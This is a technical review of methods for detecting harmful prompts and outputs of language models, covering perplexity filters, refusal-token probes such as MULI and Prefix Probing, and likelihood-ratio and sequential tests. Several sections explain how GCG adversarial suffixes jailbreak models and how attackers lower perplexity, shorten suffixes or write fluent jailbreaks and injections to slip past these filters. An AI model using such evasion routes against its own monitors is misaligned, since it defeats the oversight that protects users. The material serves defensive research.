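Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64. The product is 1/4,096, so the total surprise is 8.32 nats, the average is 2.08 nats and the perplexity is 8. The text is as hard to predict as one in which every token comes from eight equally likely options.

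Total surprise mostly measures length. A fluent answer of 300 tokens at 2 nats each totals 600 nats, while 20 tokens of gibberish at 5 nats each total 100. A threshold on the total would therefore flag the fluent answer first. Perplexity correctly ranks the gibberish as more anomalous, at about 148 compared with 7 for the answer.

A short anomaly in a long text can be hard to detect from perplexity, because perplexity averages over all tokens. Suppose 20 random tokens average 9 nats each. Adding them to a 15-token request that averages 3 nats per token raises the perplexity from 20 to about 620. Adding them to 500 tokens of similar text raises it only from 20 to about 25. A windowed score avoids this by splitting the text into short chunks, computing the perplexity of each and keeping the highest. A ten-token window inside the random string has a perplexity of about 8,100, however long the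 rest of the text is.

Scoring by window also gives benign text more chances to cross the threshold. If one benign window in 1,000 crosses it, and windows are independent, about 5% of benign texts with 50 windows will trigger a flag. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* labels individual tokens rather than windows, using neighbouring tokens as evidence, so it can mark where an inserted string starts and ends.

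*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which tests whether particular texts were in a model's training data, defines several other variants. Bits per byte divides the total surprise by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens, so models with different vocabularies can be compared. Min-K% averages over only the least probable K% of tokens. Another score takes each token's log-probability and subtracts the average log-probability expected under the model's distribution at that position. By this score, a token with a probability of 0.001 is unremarkable where any of thousands of surnames could come next, but very odd where the model gave 0.99 to a different token.

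### Why a model's own likelihood says little about harm

Perplexity has a basic limit when the model that scores an output is also the one that wrote it. At each step, the software draws a token from the model's distribution $p_n$, and the expected surprise of that draw is the distribution's entropy, $H(p_n)$. Some tokens are more surprising than this and others less, and over a long text the differences cancel. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that for a text $Y$ of $N$ tokens sampled from the model, the gap between the two averages

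$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n(Y_n) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H(p_n)$$

converges to zero as $N$ grows. Tokens can depend on earlier ones in any way, provided that the model never samples a token whose probability is below some fixed minimum. If the surprise has a standard deviation of 2 nats at every position, the gap over 400 tokens has a standard deviation of only 0.1 nats.

The proof applies to text on any subject, so a sampled guide to breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi and a sampled recipe will each have about as much surprise as the model's entropies predict. Raw perplexity may still differ between harmful and benign outputs if one kind is more formulaic, but that difference comes from style.

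The rarity of harmful outputs also does little to help detect them. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of a model's outputs is harmful, and that harmful outputs are as varied as benign ones. Rarity then adds $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats, to the total surprise of each harmful output. Over 300 tokens with the same spread as before, the total varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 35 nats, so the extra 9.2 nats are hard to detect.

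The limit applies only to text sampled from the scoring model's own distribution. Many services skew sampling towards probable tokens, which lowers the surprisal of both harmful and benign outputs. Text the model did not generate, such as a user's prompt, can be highly atypical under the model.

One way around the limit is to score outputs with a different model. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) does this for computer security. A model trained on normal system logs scores each new entry given the entries before it, and the detector flags entries with high perplexity. The method assumes that attacks change the vocabulary, syntax and order of log entries. A developer could likewise train a reference model on benign chatbot outputs, but a similar assumption is less plausible there because harmful instructions can share most of their vocabulary and grammar with harmless ones. Even under a perfect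 reference model, an unsurprising output is not necessarily normal, as the previous section explained.

### Perplexity filters

Perplexity filters became popular in 2023 as a defence against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) attacks. GCG adds a string of tokens, called an adversarial suffix, to a harmful request and swaps tokens in the suffix until the model complies. The suffix is usually gibberish, and because an optimizer writes it, even the target model's own perplexity can expose it.

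Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a whole-prompt filter and a filter with ten-token windows in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set each filter's threshold at the highest score among the plainly worded harmful requests in a standard collection, so neither filter flagged any of those requests. At most 1% of attacks with 20-token GCG suffixes got past the whole-prompt filter, and none got past the windowed one.

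Jain and colleagues then let the attacker optimize for low perplexity as well. With a small weight on perplexity, nearly all attacks passed the whole-prompt filter but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and a larger weight made the attack ineffective. Cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average attack success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share of attacks that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%.

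The filters also flagged ordinary instructions, with an average false positive rate across five models of 6.3% for whole prompts and 8.9% for windows. Jain and colleagues considered these rates unacceptable if the service discards every flagged prompt, but thought the filter could be used to trigger other defences.

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2, an older and smaller model, as the reference. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and the best single threshold was 997. But some of the roughly 175,000 ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. These were often single words or short phrases, and many contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

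*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) shows that a typo that leaves the meaning intact can raise perplexity far more than a word change that reverses it. GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" a perplexity of 237. Misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises the perplexity to 1,045, above the threshold that Alon and Kamfonas found.

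Scores are less reliable for languages other than English, partly because the reference model has seen too little text in them. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, replaced its usual reference model with GPT-2 and got worse results, especially on multilingual text. It attributes this to GPT-2's heavily English training data, which makes the model's probabilities for other languages weaker and less stable.

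To reduce false alarms, Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and prompt length. GCG prompts are long because the suffix comes after a complete request, while many of the ordinary prompts with extreme perplexity are short. The classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks in the test set, but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by hand.

Later tests have confirmed this split. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studies attacks hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings, but poorly against one that writes readable text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) found that a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 test records built from 100 fluent jailbreak prompts.

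Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prefix Probing*, used a perplexity filter as a baseline on five datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. Its average F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was between 23% and 37%, depending on the model that supplied the probabilities. Flagging every prompt in an evenly split dataset would give an F1 of 67%. The filter used a fixed perplexity threshold of 50, which may not have suited every model, but no threshold could separate harmful and harmless prompts that are equally fluent.

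The case for filtering outputs by perplexity is even weaker. When a garbled suffix succeeds, the model usually gives a fluent answer, so the text a moderator most wants to stop can have ordinary perplexity.

### MULI: reading the first response token

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so the probability of a refusal helps indicate whether a request is harmful. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) first estimated this probability by sampling 100 responses to each prompt from Llama 2 and counting how many began with a refusal phrase. The best threshold correctly classified about 80% of a set of 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the method detected none of the toxic prompts, probably because the model refused some benign prompts all 100 times. Sampling 100 responses per prompt also takes far too much computation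 for a live service.

Hu and colleagues' practical method, Moderation Using LLM Introspection (MULI), uses only the distribution over the first token of the response. Even when the model will probably comply, refusal words can be much more probable than usual. In their illustration, a role-play prompt gives "Of" (as in "Of course") a probability of 0.8 and "Sorry" only 0.03. If "Sorry" typically has a probability of 0.0001 after a benign prompt, this is 300 times its usual value.

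The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and read the logits, the raw scores that it computes for every possible first token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities $p_t(x)$.
2. Convert each probability to log-odds, $\ln p_t - \ln(1-p_t)$. In the example above, "Sorry" rises from −9.2 to −3.5.
3. Rescale each token's log-odds by its mean and standard deviation on the training prompts. Call the resulting vector $f(x)$.
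4. Compute a weighted sum and flag the prompt if it exceeds a threshold.

The score is $z(x) = \mathbf{w}^{\top} f(x) + b$. Sparse logistic regression learns the weights from labelled prompts by minimizing

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \text{BCE}\big(\sigma(z(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{w} \rVert_1$$

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which penalizes confident wrong predictions, and $y$ is 1 for toxic prompts and 0 for benign ones. The last term penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero or close to it. When the second step used raw probabilities without the logarithm, detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from 81% to 1%.

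Hu and colleagues trained and tested MULI on prompts from two collections of real conversations, ToxicChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They compared it with OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard, an open guard model. The ToxicChat test set has 4,721 benign and 362 toxic prompts, and the LMSYS-Chat-1M test set has 5,221 benign and 1,798 toxic prompts. The table gives the share of toxic prompts that each detector caught at four false positive rates.

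| Test set | Detector | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | MULI | 98.3% | 81.2% | 42.5% | 24.0% |
| ToxicChat | Llama Guard | 90.9% | 49.7% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| ToxicChat | OpenAI moderation | 86.2% | 39.0% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | MULI | 98.5% | 88.7% | 66.9% | 53.6% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Llama Guard | 93.4% | 67.5% | 7.3% | 0.3% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | OpenAI moderation | 98.2% | 81.6% | 63.7% | 57.0% |

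MULI's advantage is largest at the low false positive rates that matter in deployment, but the test sets are too small to measure those rates well. On ToxicChat, a false positive rate of 0.1% allows four false alarms, and a rate of 0.01% allows none. Zero false alarms among 4,721 prompts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.06%. Even at a true false positive rate of 0.1%, only about 4% of MULI's flags would be correct if 1 prompt in 10,000 were toxic and the prompts were otherwise like those in ToxicChat.

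MULI also had an advantage over the other two detectors because its training and test prompts came from the same collections. When Hu and colleagues trained it on LMSYS instead of ToxicChat, its detection rate on ToxicChat at a 0.1% false positive rate fell from 43% to 33%. When they trained it on ToxicChat instead of LMSYS, its detection rate on LMSYS fell from 67% to 31%. On a third dataset that neither version was trained on, both versions caught about 25%, while the other two detectors caught about 15%.

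MULI needs almost no extra computation because the model already computes the logits, and it only has to add a weighted sum of them. A developer has to run the model once on each training prompt, but does not need many prompts. Trained on nine benign prompts and one toxic prompt, MULI caught 14% of toxic ToxicChat prompts at a 0.1% false positive rate.

The learned weights suggest that MULI picks up more than refusal. With the full ToxicChat training set, "Unable" and "Cannot" had weights in the top 1%, but "Sorry" was in the middle range, where weights are usually close to zero. This may be because, when several words carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep only some of them. A version built on GPT-2, which has no safety training, caught 9% of toxic prompts at a 0.1% false positive rate, so the first-token distribution presumably also reflects the topic or style of the prompt.

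### Prefix Probing: comparing whole openings

A single token can be ambiguous, since "I" can begin either "I can't help with that" or "I can explain". Yang and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities of longer openings, including both compliant openings and refusals. Their method needs no trained classifier, only a set of openings chosen in advance for each model.

A search finds the openings using 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts. It starts with an empty string and adds one token at a time. For each candidate, it computes the average log-probability per token after the harmless prompts and subtracts the same average after the harmful prompts. It keeps the candidates with the largest differences in either direction. Candidates with large positive differences become the agreeing openings $\mathcal{A}$, and those with large negative differences become the refusing openings $\mathcal{R}$.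 The standard setup uses five of each.

When a prompt $x$ arrives, the system scores it by

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \bar{\ell}(r \mid x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{\ell}(a \mid x)$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token of an opening after that prompt. If the refusing openings average −1.6 and the agreeing ones −1.1, the score is −0.5. The model will probably comply, but a threshold of −1 would still flag the prompt. The score is a difference of two log-probabilities, but it is not the log-likelihood ratio that the ideal rule needs, because it compares two replies to one prompt instead of the prompt's probability under two distributions.

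The search found some openings that a person might choose, such as "I strongly discourage" for Qwen2.5-72B, and others that make little sense. It usually improved on openings written by hand. The AUROC rose from 0.685 to 0.871 on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.299, which is worse than chance, to 0.840 on Qwen3-8B. Openings transferred poorly between conversational models and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A reasoning model may put its refusal after those steps, in which case MULI's first token would also be the wrong place to look.

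Yang and colleagues tested Prefix Probing with eight models on five datasets, including OpenAI's moderation dataset and WildGuardTest, which contains many jailbreaks. Its average F1 was between 79% and 86%. With Qwen2.5-72B it reached 86.1%, compared with 85.6% for the best dedicated guard models. It came within about 9% of the F1 each model achieved when asked directly whether a prompt was safe, and sometimes exceeded it.

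Yang and colleagues do not report how well the method detects harmful prompts at low false positive rates. On an evenly split dataset, a detector with precision and recall of 86% flags 14% of benign prompts. If the scores of both classes were normally distributed with equal variance, the best AUROC, 0.915, would correspond to catching about 35% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, and 13% at 0.1%. These estimates are rough because real scores may have different tails. The F1 scores alone do not show that the method could replace a guard model in deployment.

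The extra delay is small because the system can store the model's internal calculations for the prompt and reuse them for each opening. With reuse, the delay was 3 to 15 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 24 to 246 milliseconds without it. On Qwen2.5-72B, using one pair of openings instead of five cut the delay from 14 to 5 milliseconds but also lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.877.

### What refusal scores depend on

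Both MULI and Prefix Probing score the prompt before any output exists. Most of the malicious prompts that Mishra and colleagues tested led to no harmful response, so a service that blocks on such a score alone will stop many exchanges that would have been harmless. It will also miss harmful answers to innocent questions. Hu and colleagues found that MULI gave low scores to some very long prompts with only a little harmful content, and high scores to some benign requests for risqué writing.

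Both methods also depend on the safety training of the model they use. In Hu and colleagues' tests, models that resisted jailbreaks better were generally better detectors. At a 0.1% false positive rate on ToxicChat, MULI caught 46% of toxic prompts with Llama 2 13B and 29% with Llama 3 8B. Reducing the numerical precision of Llama 2 7B lowered its detection rate from 44% to 18%.

A refusal score is useful against jailbreaks only if the model still assigns refusals some extra probability when it complies. Some evidence suggests that a model can identify a prompt as harmful without refusing it. When Yang and colleagues asked models to judge harmful prompts and then answer them, about 5% of the prompts got a harmful answer even though the model had labeled them unsafe. But an attacker who optimizes a prompt to make refusal less likely also lowers the score. Hu and colleagues did not test MULI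 against such attacks or on models stripped of their safety training. For those cases, they suggest running MULI on a separate, well-trained model, which loses most of the savings in computation.

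## Likelihood ratios between two language models

Perplexity under a single model cannot separate a fluent harmful answer from a fluent benign one if the model predicts both equally well. A detector can instead compare how well two models predict the text, one for harmful outputs and one for benign outputs. If each model captured the distribution of its class exactly, this comparison would give the likelihood ratio that the ideal decision rule uses.

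### One model for each class

A developer trains one language model on harmful outputs and another on benign outputs, usually starting both from the same pretrained model. Call their distributions $p_H$ and $p_B$. By the chain rule, the log-likelihood ratio of an output is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log L(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log\frac{p_H(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p_B(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

A single network can serve as both language models if it takes the class label as an extra input. *Post-Training Quantization of Generative and Discriminative LSTM Text Classifiers* (Rahaman, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes one built from an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Before each prediction, the model combines a vector for the label with the LSTM's internal state. The classifier scores the text once under each label and compares the scores.

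As an invented example, suppose that the harmful training set includes advice for burglars and the output is "Turn off the alarm".

| Token | Probability under $p_H$ | Probability under $p_B$ | Ratio | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.69 |
| off | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| alarm | 0.12 | 0.02 | 6 | 1.79 |
| Whole text | 0.00036 | 0.00002 | 18 | 2.89 |

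If both models give the end symbol the same probability, it does not change the likelihood ratio. With a prior probability of harm of 1 in 10,000, and if misses and false alarms are equally bad, the log threshold is 9.2, so the detector does not flag the output. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 2.3 and the detector flags the output, although the probability of harm is only about 0.2%.

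Perplexity averages the log-likelihood over tokens, but a likelihood ratio should use the total. The log ratio in the example averages 0.72 nats per token. Forty tokens with the same average would give a likelihood ratio of about 3.6 trillion instead of 18, yet dividing the log ratio by length would give both texts the same score.

In a chatbot, both models should also take the prompt $c$ into account. Bayes' rule then becomes

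$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid c, x)}{P(\text{benign} \mid c, x)} = \frac{p_H(x \mid c)}{p_B(x \mid c)} \times \frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid c)}{P(\text{benign} \mid c)}$$

The prior is now the share of responses to that prompt that are harmful. If 1 in 100 responses to a request for malware is harmful, and both kinds of error are equally bad, the threshold for that request is 99 instead of 9,999. A detector that uses one prior for every prompt ignores how the chance of a harmful response depends on the prompt.

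### How much evidence a token carries

For harmful outputs, the expected log-likelihood ratio is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the benign distribution from the harmful one. For benign outputs, it is minus the divergence in the other direction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_H}[\log L(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(p_H \,\|\, p_B), \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_B}[\log L(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(p_B \,\|\, p_H)$$

These divergences are sums over tokens, so short outputs usually provide little evidence. If each token of a harmful output contributes 0.05 nats on average, 20 tokens contribute 1 nat, which multiplies the odds of harm by 2.7. The total reaches the threshold of 9.2 nats after 184 tokens on average. Because the total varies by chance, detecting 95% of harmful outputs takes about 390 tokens, assuming the log ratios are roughly normally distributed.

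Tokens also contribute unequally to the log-likelihood ratio. Most tokens in a guide to breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi would be just as likely in ordinary router instructions, so a few words would supply most of the total. A short threat can be easy to detect if its few words are rare in benign text.

Starting both models from the same pretrained model helps because many of their errors are then similar and cancel. Longer outputs provide more evidence, but errors that differ between the models also add up over the text. Suppose the harmful training set happens to contain more foreign-language text, so $p_H$ predicts each token of a harmless Faroese poem 0.05 nats better than $p_B$ does. Over 300 tokens, the error is 15 nats, which multiplies the estimated odds of harm by more than three million.

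### Stopping a generation early

A detector can update the sum after every token and stop the generation once the evidence is strong enough. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s, gives a rule for this. For a target false positive rate $\alpha$ and a target miss rate $\beta$, it sets two limits on the running log ratio:

$$\text{upper} = \log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{lower} = \log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

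The detector halts the generation if the sum reaches the upper limit and stops checking if it reaches the lower one. With $\alpha = 0.01\%$ and $\beta = 5\%$, the limits are 9.16 and −3.0. If the evidence averages 0.05 nats per token in either direction, Wald's approximations imply that a decision takes about 170 tokens on average for harmful outputs and 60 for benign ones. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 290.

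The bound on false alarms has a simple proof. Each prefix at which the running ratio first reaches some value $A$ is at least $A$ times as probable under $p_H$ as under $p_B$. The total probability of these prefixes is at most 1 under $p_H$, so it is at most $1/A$ under $p_B$. A limit of 10,000 on the ratio therefore gives a false positive rate of at most 0.01%, however many times the detector checks.

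This proof allows tokens to depend on each other in any way, but it requires exact probabilities. Wald's estimates of how many tokens the test needs, and the classical proof that no other test needs fewer on average, also assume independent observations. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses the test to study how many tokens it takes to show that one language model predicts text better than another. It first assumes independent samples, then extends the derivation to text with stable long-run statistics, but notes that natural language can depend on words arbitrarily far back.

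*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) also contrasts classical sequential testing with generated text, which has complex dependencies and unknown distributions. It uses e-processes, running measures of evidence that stay valid whenever testing stops. An exact likelihood ratio is one example. The method determines when an answer contains enough information, not whether it is harmful, and must still handle unknown conditional expectations.

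With estimated models, a safer way to control false alarms is to record the highest value the running ratio reaches on each of a set of benign outputs, and set the threshold from those maxima. A threshold based only on scores for finished outputs would be too low, because the ratio for a benign output can rise above it midway and then fall back.

Wald's test also assumes that the whole text comes from one distribution. An answer may begin with 200 harmless tokens, at −0.05 nats per token, and then turn harmful. The sum would pass the lower limit after about 60 tokens, and the detector would stop checking before the harm began. Without a lower limit, the sum would fall to −10 and then need about 380 harmful tokens to reach the upper limit. CUSUM, a standard fix, resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative. The resets give benign text more chances to cross the upper limit, so the simple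 bound no longer applies.

Recent streaming monitors use other scores with similar stopping rules. *LEMON* (2026) formalizes a system that checks each new token before delivering it and halts at the first flagged one, so the user receives only the text before it. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) stops only after flagging $k$ tokens. A smaller $k$ catches more harm but causes more false alarms. Unlike a running likelihood ratio, this count gives a borderline flagged token the same weight as an obvious one.

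### A pretrained model as a stand-in

Developers often have plenty of benign text and few harmful examples. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, avoid the need for a model of the unwanted text. They fine-tune a pretrained model on normal data and use the original model to represent everything else:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)}$$

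A high score means that fine-tuning made the text less probable, or raised its probability less than that of normal text. Because gibberish is improbable under both models, much of its improbability cancels in the ratio.

In one special case, this stand-in gives the ideal ranking. Suppose that the pretrained model describes all of a service's outputs, of which a share $\pi$ is harmful, and the fine-tuned model describes only the benign ones. Then

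$$\frac{p_{\text{pretrained}}(x)}{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi L(x)$$

This score rises with $L(x)$, so it ranks outputs in the same order. But if 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, an output with a likelihood ratio of 100 has a score of only 1.01, and one with a ratio of 9,999 has a score of about 2. On the log scale, these scores are 0.01 and 0.69 nats for the whole text, and small errors in either model could easily exceed that. A real pretrained model also differs from the fine-tuned one in topic and style, which may affect the score much more.

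Zhang and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2 and Mistral models. The table gives AUROCs for detecting the unfamiliar text with the raw likelihood from Llama-7B and with the ratio.

| Normal data | Unfamiliar data | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE (sentence pairs) | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDb (full film reviews) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
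| SNIPS (spoken-style commands) | Two held-out kinds of command | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| ROSTD (commands) | Out-of-scope commands | 0.960 | 0.994 |
| CLINC150 (commands) | Out-of-scope commands | 0.821 | 0.917 |

Text length probably explains most of the 0.008. Zhang and colleagues point out that newsgroup posts are much longer than SST-2 sentences, and raw likelihood falls with every token. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives average lengths of about 25 tokens for SST-2 and 310 for IMDb. At 3 nats per token, the total surprise would be 75 nats for the average SST-2 text and 930 for the average IMDb text. Of the seven unfamiliar datasets tested, only IMDb had a likelihood AUROC above 0.5. The other six values ranged from 0.001 to 0.063.

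Reversing the ranking turns an AUROC of 0.008 into 0.992, so a detector that flagged short texts might have done very well. A per-token average such as perplexity would have been a fairer baseline than total likelihood.

Length may also help the ratio separate the two kinds of text. Suppose fine-tuning improves predictions by 0.2 nats per token on newsgroup posts and changes nothing elsewhere. A 300-token post then has a log score of −60 and a 25-token film sentence has a score of 0, so the two are easy to separate. A 25-token post would score only −5. The IMDb result is better evidence that the ratio measures more than length, since those reviews are long too. SNIPS is also more informative than SST-2 because its normal and unfamiliar texts are the same kind of short command. The improvement on SNIPS, from 0.912 to 0.993, is smaller but still substantial.

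On CLINC150, the method did worse than a detector that also used labels for the 150 kinds of normal command, which reached an AUROC of 0.982. An earlier study with the much smaller GPT-2 had found that the ratio did worse than another method, and Zhang and colleagues attribute their better results to larger models. However, moving from Llama-7B to Llama-13B made little difference, with AUROCs of 0.995 on SNIPS and 0.915 on CLINC150.

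### The spam test

The same researchers also fine-tuned Llama-7B on legitimate messages from four spam datasets. One version of the detector again used the pretrained model to represent unwanted text. The other used a second copy fine-tuned on spam, so its score was a likelihood ratio between models of the two classes.

| Dataset | Likelihood | Ratio, no spam data | Ratio, spam-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
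| Ling-Spam | 0.552 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| SMS | 0.960 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.998 |
| Enron | 0.721 | 0.991 | 0.999 |

Without spam data, raw likelihood beat the ratio on SMS and, narrowly, on SpamAssassin. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because SMS spam contains deliberate misspellings and SpamAssassin messages contain header data, neither of which a pretrained model of ordinary language represents very well. When the model in the numerator gives unwanted text too little probability, that low probability cancels part of the evidence against the text.

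Training the numerator on real spam fixed this, but simpler classifiers given the same spam also did well. Naive Bayes had AUROCs between 0.971 and 1.000, and RoBERTa, a discriminative language-model classifier, had AUROCs between 0.997 and 1.000. These results support modelling the unwanted class, but do not show that a likelihood ratio is the best way to use examples of it.

These experiments test domain shift and spam rather than harmful outputs in general. Harmful outputs are often harder to distinguish from benign ones than film reviews are from forum posts.

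### Scoring the question, the answer or both

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the ratio could detect questions outside a specialized chatbot's field. The fine-tuned model first answered each question. They then computed the ratio for the question alone, the answer alone, the pair together, and the answer given the question. The table shows the AUROC when the questions outside the field came from SQuAD 2.0, a general reading-comprehension dataset.

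| Normal questions | Question | Answer | Pair | Answer given question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.112 | 0.546 | 0.536 | 0.688 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| CaseHOLD (law) | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 0.902 | 0.794 | 0.897 | 0.576 |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, scoring the answer given the question worked better for mathematics than scoring the answer alone, and scoring the question alone worked better for medicine. These results don't support their conclusion that scoring the answer alone works best throughout. That score was the least erratic, though. Its AUROC never fell far below 0.5, whereas each of the other three scores reversed the ranking in some tests.

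Under Bayes' rule, the right quantity for moderating a response is the likelihood ratio of the answer given the question, with the question's own evidence included in the prior. This ratio had an AUROC of 0.392 on law, so the Bayesian argument does not guarantee good performance when the models are imperfect. The pretrained model also represents general language, not bad answers in particular.

### Generative and discriminative classifiers

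Even with examples of both classes, a developer might get better results by estimating the label directly. Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan compared the two approaches in 2001, using naive Bayes as the generative classifier and logistic regression as the discriminative one. Naive Bayes approached its final error rate with fewer examples, but logistic regression had a lower final error rate. In their analysis, the number of examples needed grows logarithmically with the number of features for naive Bayes and linearly for logistic regression. Both results are explained by naive Bayes's assumption that features are independent within each class, which speeds up learning but can leave an error that more examples don't remove.

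Kasa and colleagues tested whether this pattern holds for transformers. They trained models from scratch on nine text datasets, using between 128 and 4,096 examples and then each full training set, which had between 6,920 and 120,000 examples. They compared three model sizes and repeated every run with three random seeds. The discriminative model was an encoder with a classification layer. The standard generative model put the label before the text and compared the text's likelihood under each label, as a two-model ratio compares its likelihood under each model.

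The generative group also included a masked language model, which predicts hidden words from the words on both sides, and a diffusion model, which reconstructs text from a masked version. Both classified a text by filling in a missing label.

| Model size | Small training sets | Full training sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | All near chance | Encoder best |
| 6 layers | Diffusion best | Encoder ahead of diffusion |
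| 12 layers | Standard generative and diffusion models ahead of encoder | Masked model best |

The 12-layer results partly support Ng and Jordan. The standard generative model beat the encoder when labels were scarce and lost its advantage as labels increased. One-layer models did not show this pattern, and the masked model's success at 12 layers goes against the idea that a purely discriminative model should win with enough data.

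The advantage on small training sets is attractive for moderation because harmful examples are often scarce. However, only the standard generative model computes the likelihood ratio described here, and none of the models were pretrained. One of the nine datasets covered hate speech and offensive language, and most of the others covered sentiment, emotion or news topics. The results may therefore not carry over to a pretrained model fine-tuned on a few hundred harmful outputs.

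The standard generative model was also more sensitive to damaged text. Kasa and colleagues measured what percentage of tokens they could remove before a 12-layer model lost 10% of its best score. The limit was 37.8% for the generative model and 51.1% for the encoder. When they replaced tokens with random ones instead, the limits were 28.9% and 32.2%.

Rahaman and colleagues found a similar weakness in LSTMs. Both noisy inputs and reduced numerical precision, which saves memory, affected generative classifiers more than discriminative ones. Part of the reason may be that generative classifiers rely on a small difference between two large numbers. If a text has a surprise of 900 nats under one model and 910 under the other, a 1% error in either number is almost as large as the difference between them.

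The generative method also takes more computation, because it needs one run for each class. Putting the label after the text takes only one run, but the model then estimates the label given the text, as guard models do. Kasa and colleagues found that this version generally did worse than the standard generative method on small training sets and better on large ones.

### Models of toxic and safe text

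Earlier work used class-conditional language models to control toxic text. GeDi, which Salesforce researchers introduced in 2020, uses a small language model conditioned on either of two opposite labels, such as toxic and non-toxic. At each step, GeDi uses Bayes' rule to estimate how each possible next token would change the probability of the wanted label. It then makes a larger model more likely to choose tokens that favour that label. The same calculation could score a finished text, but GeDi's main purpose was to steer generation.

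Some recent methods resemble comparing a harmful model with a benign one. However, Yang and colleagues' Prefix Probing takes all its probabilities from one model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses two models, an original and an altered version, but only to estimate how often harm occurs.

A detector could use an output's probability under the altered version, which gives harmful answers more readily, as the numerator of its likelihood ratio. However, if the alteration mainly makes the model more compliant, it would also raise the probability of helpful answers to harmless questions. The ratio would then partly measure compliance, and the developer would still need harmful examples to check the detector.

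### Two predictors of embeddings

In *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (August 2026), Akrout, Kotevska and Wilson use a related design that compares prediction errors instead of token probabilities. They convert each token of a response to an embedding, reduce each embedding to 500 numbers, and add products of some of those numbers. They then fit one matrix to safe responses and another to unsafe responses, each to predict the next embedding from the current one. They fit a separate pair to prompts.

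If $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $S_{\text{safe}}$ are the total squared errors of the two sets of predictors, the score is

$$\Delta = \sqrt{S_{\text{unsafe}}} - \sqrt{S_{\text{safe}}}$$

The detector flags an exchange when $\Delta$ falls below a threshold. A negative score means that the unsafe predictors fit the text better.

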